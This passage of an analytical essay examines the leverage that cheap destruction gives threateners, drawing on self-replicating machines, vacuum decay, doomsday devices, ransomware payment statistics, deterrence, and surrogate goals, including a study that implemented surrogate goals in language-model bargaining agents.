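Bacteria have never done this, because they run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. Machines would face limits too. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied "ecophagy", in which tiny machines consume the living world to copy themselves. He assumed that converting a kilogram of living matter would use about 100 million joules, most of it ending up as heat.

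At that rate, consuming all life on Earth in a day would release about ten times as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun in that time. According to Freitas, machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take around 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. He concluded that in every scenario he examined, people who kept watch could notice the machines early enough to stop them.

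Early detection matters so much because the defenders can have replicators too. Suppose an attacker releases one gram of machines, and the defenders have a ton in storage that can double at the same speed. The attacker's machines need 20 doublings to match that stockpile. If they double once a day, the defenders have nearly three weeks to notice them. Storing a hundred times as many machines would add only about another week, so money for defense may do more good if it is spent on sensors. One reader commenting on *Space settlement and the time of perils* likewise argues that hostile replicators have no particular advantage over peaceful ones.

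In space, distance slows the machines down as well. If hostile probes flew ten light-years at a time at half the speed of light and spent 100 years building copies between flights, they would take about 1,100 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. A radio warning sent when they set out would arrive in 100 years, giving the inhabitants about 1,000 years to prepare.

Hunting probes might not remove the threat completely, though. In 2019 the astronomer Duncan Forgan modeled self-replicating probes that spread between stars while other probes preyed on them. In many of his models the prey remained numerous. The same happens with foxes and rabbits, because foxes starve when rabbits become rare, which leaves the last rabbits fairly safe. A defender could avoid this by building hunters that run on starlight instead of consuming their prey.

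The greater danger is that probes could reach an empty star system, build collectors there unseen for decades, and then attack with the power of a whole star. Their neighbors would then have only the defenses they have against any other well-equipped attacker, which are distance, dodging and deflection. To prevent this, a civilization would have to watch even the systems it had not settled.

### More star systems, more chances

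Jordan Stone, who led the survey of physicists, thinks that spreading out may make a civilization less safe (*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, 2025). If any one settlement could release something that destroys all the others, each new settlement adds another chance that somebody will, by accident or on purpose. Stone accepts that dispersal protects people against asteroids and local wars.

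Suppose each star system has a probability p of doing this in any century. With N independent systems, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If p is one in a trillion and there are 100 billion systems, the chance is about 10 percent in the first century and more than 99 percent after 5,000 years.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a model in which spreading to more planets first lowers the risk of losing every civilization and then raises it. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all of them. Survivors on any planet can resettle the others. With one planet, the risk is about 10 percent per century. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, which combines a one-in-a-million chance that all six fail separately and a six-in-a-million chance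 that one destroys the rest. With a million planets, the risk is 63 percent per century.

Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but his model shows that adding backups can increase the danger. He suggests that most settlements might be unable to cause such a disaster, perhaps because their people live in virtual worlds and cannot affect anything outside.

Other replies question whether the chances add up like this. Michael St. Jules points out that the chances are not independent if we don't know whether such a weapon is possible. If there is a 25 percent chance that it is, the total risk can't exceed 25 percent, however many systems people settle. Each peaceful century should also make the survivors more confident that they are safe, although Tegmark and Bostrom's warning about relying on one's own survival as evidence applies to them too.

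N also depends on the resources the weapon requires. If triggering vacuum decay takes the resources of a whole galaxy, its 100 billion separately governed systems would have to cooperate, and many of them would have a chance to refuse. They therefore don't count as 100 billion possible culprits.

Stone answers the objection that the weapon may not exist by listing many possible ones, including self-replicating machines, strange matter and discoveries nobody has yet made. He thinks at least one of them is probably real. He also gave a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible. Lukas Finnveden objected that the survey's similar figure was for the vacuum being metastable, not for anyone being able to trigger its decay. Stone replied that advanced enough technology could do anything physics permits. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physicists can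 describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

Stone also notes that countries took thousands of years to create, and that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Like Burke's comparison, this leaves out the resources needed for defense. Stone has since moved toward thinking that defense has the advantage in space, though he still treats vacuum decay as an exception.

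If an exception exists, the only defense is to stop everyone from using it. Stone concludes that a government would have to know of every route to such a disaster, watch for it everywhere and be impossible to overthrow, and he admits this sounds authoritarian. Buck, a commenter, thinks people would probably just send AI monitors along with the settlers to enforce a few laws. Those monitors might be enough to catch a machine as large as an Oort cloud, which is hard to hide. A gram of replicators would be much harder to find, but the neighbors would have more time to respond to it.

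### A weapon that also kills its owner

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine, a computer connected to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth. It would set them off automatically if an enemy did something forbidden. He guessed that the United States could build one within about ten years for $10 billion to $100 billion. The machine would be cheap and terrifying, and an enemy would find it hard to doubt that it would respond. But nobody could control it once it was running, and Kahn rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone.

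A victim may doubt that the owner of such a weapon would release it, because doing so after the victim refused to pay would kill the owner and gain him nothing. The machine's automatic response makes the threat more believable by taking away the owner's choice, provided he can prove that there is no hidden off switch. But the machine could also go off by mistake and kill him. If the chance of that is one percent each year, it is 63 percent over a century.

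The weapon's reach creates more difficulties for its owner. Everyone it could kill has a reason to stop him, including people he wants nothing from. A victim who pays is still in range the next day, and a second threatener with the same weapon might demand the opposite. Moving out of range of a vacuum bubble would not help a threatener, because a payment sent from the same place at the same time as the bubble could not reach him either.

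Replicators would be easier to use for extortion than a bubble, because their maker could program them to spare him. He would have to trust that instruction to survive being copied trillions of times, but error-correcting codes could make mistakes extremely rare. He could also threaten to release them in only one place. However, his victims could fight back against replicators, which they could not do against a bubble.

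A threat of total destruction is most believable when the person making it would not mind carrying it out. Stone thinks the most likely motive for releasing such a weapon is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale. Someone who believed an empty universe would be better than the present one could make a believable threat without Kahn's computer. Others might be able to bargain with him by reducing the suffering he objected to. But if they could not reduce it enough, he would have no reason to make a demand before acting.

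## How much leverage cheap destruction gives a threatener

Someone who wants to empty the universe has little to bargain over, but most threateners would rather collect a payment than carry out their threat. The most that one of them can extract is his leverage, and it depends on what else the victim could do. Suppose she can concede an amount P, buy protection that makes the attack fail for D, or do nothing and lose L. She will concede only if P is no higher than the cheaper of the other two, so the cap on his leverage is

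min(D, L)

Suppose the victim's loss, L, is 1,000 and the attack cost, A, is 1. If protection costs 50, the victim will concede at most 50, because she would rather buy protection than pay more. If protection costs 5,000, she will concede at most 1,000, because above that she would do better to accept the loss. A victim who bargains well may pay much less than these maximums.

The cost of the attack, A, doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it from 1 to 40 would leave the cap at 50 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. But A does affect whether the victim believes the threat. Once she has refused, carrying it out gains the threatener only a reputation, so she may doubt that he would spend 40 on it, though she can easily believe he would spend 1. More parties can also afford an attack that costs 1.

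The threatener's wealth matters too, because D depends on how large an attack he could make. Suppose he has 10 to spend and the exchange ratio is a constant 0.2, roughly what it was for interceptors that cost as much as missiles. The victim must then spend 50 to stop him. If the ratio is 20, as it was for the dummy launchers, she must spend only 0.5, so he can extract at most a twentieth of what his weapons cost. He might still profit, because if she pays, he keeps the weapons and can threaten somebody else with them.

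### Protection that only partly works

Few defenses stop every attack. Suppose that spending x on protection leaves a chance q(x) that the attack succeeds. The victim then expects to lose x + q(x)L in total, and she will choose the x that makes this as small as possible. The cap becomes

min over x of [x + q(x)L]

Take L = 1,000 and q(x) = e^(−x/20), so that each 20 she spends removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The sum is smallest when one more unit of spending saves exactly one unit of expected loss:

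(L/20)e^(−x/20) = 1, which gives x = 20 ln(L/20) ≈ 78

At that point the attack has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, which makes her expected loss 20, and the cap is about 98. She can never buy complete safety, but she would still concede less than a tenth of what she stands to lose. A victim who especially dislikes risk would concede more.

With this kind of protection, the cap rises slowly as the stakes rise: increasing L from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it from 98 to about 144. If protection were half as effective, so that removing the same share of the risk took 40 instead of 20, the cap for L = 1,000 would be 169. But some risks can't be reduced below a certain level. If a flaw shared by all her defenses keeps the chance of loss from falling below 5 percent, she will concede at least 5 percent of L to a skilled threatener, however well she spends her money.

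She also needs time to buy the protection. If she has already spent the 78 when the threat arrives, she will concede at most 20 more. If she has spent nothing and the attack could come tomorrow, she will concede up to the full 1,000, even though protection would have been cheap a year earlier.

### Doubtful, repeated and competing threats

So far the victim has faced one threatener, who is sure to attack if she refuses and sure to leave her alone if she pays. Suppose instead that he attacks with probability p if she refuses and with probability r if she pays. Then she concedes at most

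min(D, pL) − rL

How much a target will pay often depends less on whether she expects an attack if she refuses than on whether she trusts the threatener to hold off once paid. Suppose an attack would cost her L = 1,000 and protection costs D = 50. The chance that he attacks if she refuses, p, would have to fall below 5 percent before it reduced the most she would pay. But if there is a 10 percent chance that he attacks even after she pays, paying leaves her with an expected loss of 100, so she would do better to buy protection for 50 and pay him nothing. If protection instead costs 5,000 and he is certain to attack if she refuses, the same 10 percent chance lowers the most she would pay only from 1,000 to 900.

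A threatener may also keep his word for a year and then come back. Suppose he demands 40 every year, and protection that lasts ten years costs 50. A victim who compares 40 with 50 each time will pay every year and lose 400 over the decade. Protection costs only 5 a year over that period, so a victim who looks ahead will pay the threatener no more than 5 a year.

When attacks are cheap, many parties can make the same threat. If 100 people threaten something worth 1,000 to its owner, and she can protect it from all of them for 50, they can extract at most 50 in total, or 0.5 each on average. If protection is too expensive, they can extract at most 1,000 in total, and only if she can trust every one of them to stop once paid, because any one of them can destroy the thing. If their demands add up to more than 1,000, she does best to pay nobody, and some of them may then carry out their threats.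 Cheap attacks can therefore reduce what each threatener earns while making destruction more likely.

Ignorance can have the same result even with a single threatener. Suppose victims can't protect themselves, half of them would lose 1,000 in an attack and the other half 200, and the threatener can't tell which are which. If he demands 200, everyone pays. If he demands 1,000, half of them pay and he collects 500 on average, so he prefers the higher demand. The other half refuse, and he has to attack them or lose his reputation, so half the threats end in destruction even though nobody has made a mistake.

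### What threats cost when nobody carries them out

Defense spending reduces a victim's losses, but it is also a loss, because she could have used the resources for something she values. Suppose trading with a neighbor would be worth 60 to her, but the contact would let him threaten her. If she spends 50 on full protection, she gains only 10 from knowing him. With only the partial protection described above, she loses up to 98 to the threat, even if he never attacks, and would be better off if they had never met. A defense that works against everyone is more worthwhile, since with ten such neighbors she would gain 600 from trade and still spend only 50.

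Protection also has to cover many people whom nobody would have attacked. If 1,000 households each spend 50 because a threatener might choose any one of them, together they spend 50,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000. A mature civilization that scatters its habitats uses more fuel and thinks more slowly, whether or not an enemy exists.

In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that threats could affect groups unfairly, because people with the right moral views may be less willing to make them. These people would then often give in to threats without ever gaining from threats of their own, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

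### Backups and stolen files

Ransomware gives the best evidence on how protection affects payments, because gangs have encrypted the files of thousands of organizations and offered to sell them the key. A victim can't make backups after the ransom note appears, so what she stands to lose depends on her earlier choices. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models a victim who pays only if the demand is no higher than the value of the data she expects to lose for good. She makes more backups than she would want against ordinary computer failures only if gangs ask for a lot.

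Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Ransomware Economics*, studied attacks on organizations between 2019 and 2022, using Dutch police files and the records of a company that helps victims respond. Of the 430 victims for whom they knew what was paid, 28 percent had paid something. The share varied widely with the state of their backups:

| Backups | Victims | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
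| Kept, but nothing recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |

Victims who could recover everything rarely paid, as the cap predicts. Surprisingly, victims without backups paid less often than those whose backups had failed. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organizations with valuable data are more likely to make backups. If so, many victims without backups had little to lose, and a low L limits payments just as a low D does.

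University of Twente's *Ransomware*, a summary of Meurs's doctoral research, puts the effect much higher, reporting that recoverable backups make payment 27 times less likely. That number matches the fall in the odds of paying in the regression, which adjusts for other differences between victims. Odds exaggerate differences when read as probabilities, and the unadjusted share of victims who paid fell only from 27 to 11 percent. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends a good deal on the comparison.

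Insurance had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but among those who did, insured victims paid 2.7 times as much as uninsured ones. This also fits the cap, because if an insurer covers half of any payment, a victim willing to lose 50 of her own money can pay 100.

Criminals got around backups by copying files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) traces this method to a gang called Maze, which began using it in November 2019 and published the files of victims who refused to pay. Backups let a victim restore her files, but they don't prevent a gang from publishing its copies. One victim in the study had working backups and paid only to keep customers' data off the internet. Another asked what the gang had taken, saw from the list that the files were unimportant, and refused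 to pay because L was small. The gang published the files.

After negotiation, gangs that had stolen data demanded an average of about €1.8 million, compared with €135,000 where they had not. The difference remains after adjusting for victims' revenue, although gangs may have chosen richer victims to steal from. In the regression in *Ransomware Economics*, theft multiplied the amount paid by 4.4, though it did not clearly make victims more likely to pay. Gangs sometimes falsely claimed to have stolen data, since a victim who can't check may pay anyway.

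More recently, victims have become much less willing to pay for silence. Coveware, a company that advises victims, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* that about 25 percent of victims paid after the first mass theft by a gang called CL0P, in 2021, and about 2.5 percent after the largest, in 2023. In 2024 none of Coveware's clients paid. CL0P's 2025 campaign earned very little, even though the stolen files were sensitive and most victims could not tell what the gang had taken. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when a gang had stolen data without encrypting it, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

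The most likely explanation is that victims stopped believing payment would protect them, since the files had not become less valuable. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole the sales records of many companies from a software firm called Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second gang turned out to have kept samples. Coveware adds that a victim who pays must still notify regulators and may still face lawsuits. In the terms used above, r has come close to p, so a victim gains little by paying.

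A few victims still pay large sums. Coveware reports that the average payment in that quarter was $1.88 million, while the median was only $150,000. A handful of large payments raised the average, driven partly by a gang that stole confidential records from law firms, whose members sometimes walked into an office posing as computer technicians. The secrecy of these records is worth a great deal to the firms' clients, and a backup can't stop thieves from releasing them.

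A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) is less encouraging. In it, 48 percent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, about the same as the average over four years, although 66 percent restored data from backups. At least 14 percent did both, since the two shares add up to 114 percent. Coveware's figures cover only its own clients, who have hired people to advise them, and include thefts without encryption. Victims in general therefore probably pay more often than its clients do, and it is unclear how far their payment rate has fallen. Backups also do not bring L down to zero, since *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million before any ransom.

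Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, 28.8 percent of victims paid in 2025, down from 78.9 percent in 2022. Yet the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half in 2025, and their total income hardly changed. Coveware thinks extortion by data theft alone survives because it is cheap and gangs can try it on many victims at once.

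### Threats carried out on the threatener's own ground

A gang that threatens to publish stolen files no longer needs access to the victim's computers. Alice's threat to mistreat animals requires even less access, since she never needed access to anything of Bob's.

For Bob, D is the cost of stopping her on her own territory, which would probably mean invading. If Millidge is right that a mature defender can hold off a much stronger attacker, D is very large and the cap is L. Cheap defense therefore lowers the cap on threats to Bob's home but can raise it on threats she would carry out on her own territory.

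L then depends on how much disvalue Alice can create with her resources. Suppose we measure both sides' resources by the good Bob could do with them, and let k be the disvalue, by his standards, that one unit can create. If Alice commits 10 units and k is 1, Bob stands to lose 10, so she can extract at most 10. If k is 100, she can extract up to 1,000 with the same 10 units. If k is 1,000, a party with a thousandth of all resources could threaten a loss as large as all the good everyone else could do.

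Moorhouse and MacAskill's condition is that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would compensate for them. This means that k, the harm a unit of resources can do relative to the good it can do, may be far above 1. The value of k also determines how much harm comes from threats that people carry out. Suppose these threats use 1 percent of all resources and everyone else uses the remaining 99 percent to do good. If each percent used for good adds 1 unit of value, the total value is 99 − k. If k is 1, the total is 98 out of a possible 100. If k is 99, the harm cancels all the good, and if k is higher, the future is worse than an empty one.

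Nobody knows what k is. Shulman's argument that pain and pleasure should take about the same resources to produce suggests that k is near 1 for someone who weighs them equally. If k is near 1, a small party has only small leverage. But k also depends on the victim's values, and a threatener can choose victims for whom k is high.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to threats that people carry out. The main exception is a view on which there is a limit to how good the future can be, goods and bads count toward a single total, and bads don't weigh especially heavily. On that view, the future could come close to the best possible even if people carried out threats. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill are very unsure which view is right, they think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

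### Refusal, retaliation and law

A victim who can't stop a threat by defending against it can try to make it unprofitable, most simply by committing never to pay. A threatener who believes the commitment has no reason to threaten her. The fall in CL0P's income suggests that refusing can work when many victims do it.

When attacks are cheap, threats stay profitable unless nearly everyone refuses to pay. Suppose a threatener demands 50 from each victim and spends A on attacking each one who refuses. If A is 25, he profits only if more than a third of them pay. If A is 1, he profits if more than one in 51 pay. CL0P's 2023 campaign hit between 2,000 and 3,000 organizations, so even a payment rate of 2.5 percent meant 50 to 75 payments. Each victim who pays makes the threat more profitable against everyone else, but she may have a very good reason to pay. Veeam, the backup company that owns Coveware,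 cites research that found death rates 35 to 41 percent higher in hospitals hit by ransomware.

A commitment to refuse demands can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Tobias Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) that threateners lose by such commitments and so have a reason to punish people who make them. They would attack whatever the victim cares about most. If the victim has committed in advance to refusing and the threatener to attacking, neither can back down.

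Deterrence is well suited to a world where destruction is cheap, because the victim can use cheap destruction too. But the victim must know who attacked and be willing to destroy something the attacker values. Bob could deter Alice by threatening something she loves, but if that is her children, a decent person would not harm them, and Alice may know that. Deterrence also adds a second threat to the first, so when it fails, both sides lose something.

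A law against extortion would relieve victims of having to defend or avenge themselves. Arrests, sanctions and website seizures have had some success against ransomware. According to the University of Twente, nearly half of the gangs targeted this way stopped operating, and no single measure worked clearly better than the rest. But the police can act only on attacks they know about. Of 55 Dutch victims in the response company's records, 21 had not reported the attack to the police.

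It is less clear who would enforce the law between civilizations, or why everyone would accept it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to all sides. A group that expects to gain from making threats would want something in return for giving them up, and that demand might itself be a kind of extortion.

Such a law would also have to distinguish threats from trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. Suppose Alice farms animals for meat and offers to stop if Bob pays her. This is a trade, and both may be glad of it. If she farms them only because she knows Bob will pay her to stop, she is making a threat. The animals, the offer and the price could be the same in both cases, so a court would have to find out what Alice would have done if Bob had not existed.

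### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann accepts that people will make threats and proposes a way to make them harmless when carried out. The victim adds a surrogate goal, something she had no reason to care about before. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If she now minds such a sphere as much as being killed, a threatener can demand money by threatening to make one. She responds as she would to a death threat, which sometimes means refusing. If she refuses and he makes the sphere, nothing bad has happened by her original values.

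A target with a surrogate goal still loses whatever she concedes, as Baumann stresses. The surrogate goal doesn't change the cap on concessions, but it removes the harm from threats that are carried out, which Bob's defenses can't prevent in Alice's case. If Bob minded Alice burning her own money as much as he minded her mistreating animals, she could threaten to burn the money instead, and the animals would be safe whether or not he gave in.

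For a surrogate goal to work, the threatener has to find the new target about as attractive as the old one. If it is less attractive, he will ignore it, and if it is more attractive, the victim has made extortion more profitable. Suppose she values her house at 1,000 and could protect it for 50, so nobody can extract more than 50 by threatening it. Her surrogate goal is to prevent the creation of a sphere, which the threatener can make in his own workshop without her being able to stop him. If she cares about preventing the sphere as much as she values the house, he can extract up to 1,000, so she should value preventing it at only 50. Surrogate goals therefore fit most naturally where she couldn't have blocked the original threat either.

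People can't easily choose what to care about, though Baumann suggests that anger at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for the country's real interests. The proposal is more practical for AI agents that bargain on somebody's behalf. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried it with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one of their examples, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The surrogate threat is to burn the $100 instead, which costs the rival the same and does the business no harm.

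Researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that never mentions surrogate goals. The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be more willing to refuse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's handling of everything else unchanged.

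These results show that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but the proposal works only if the threatener believes that she does. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that people usually judge what others care about by watching what they do, as when they infer that someone who looks both ways before crossing the road wants to live. But a surrogate goal should not affect ordinary behavior, so the victim never does anything about platinum spheres, and a threatener has no evidence that she minds them. She could spend resources on preventing spheres to convince him, but that would be a waste by her original values. Baumann hopes that the makers of advanced AI systems could let outsiders inspect the systems' goals directly.

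Private information is harder to deal with, because the threatener knows better than the victim what each attack would cost him. If the attack involving platinum would cost him more than she supposed, he will go back to threatening her life. She can allow for such errors by making the surrogate a more tempting target, but then she must expect to concede more.
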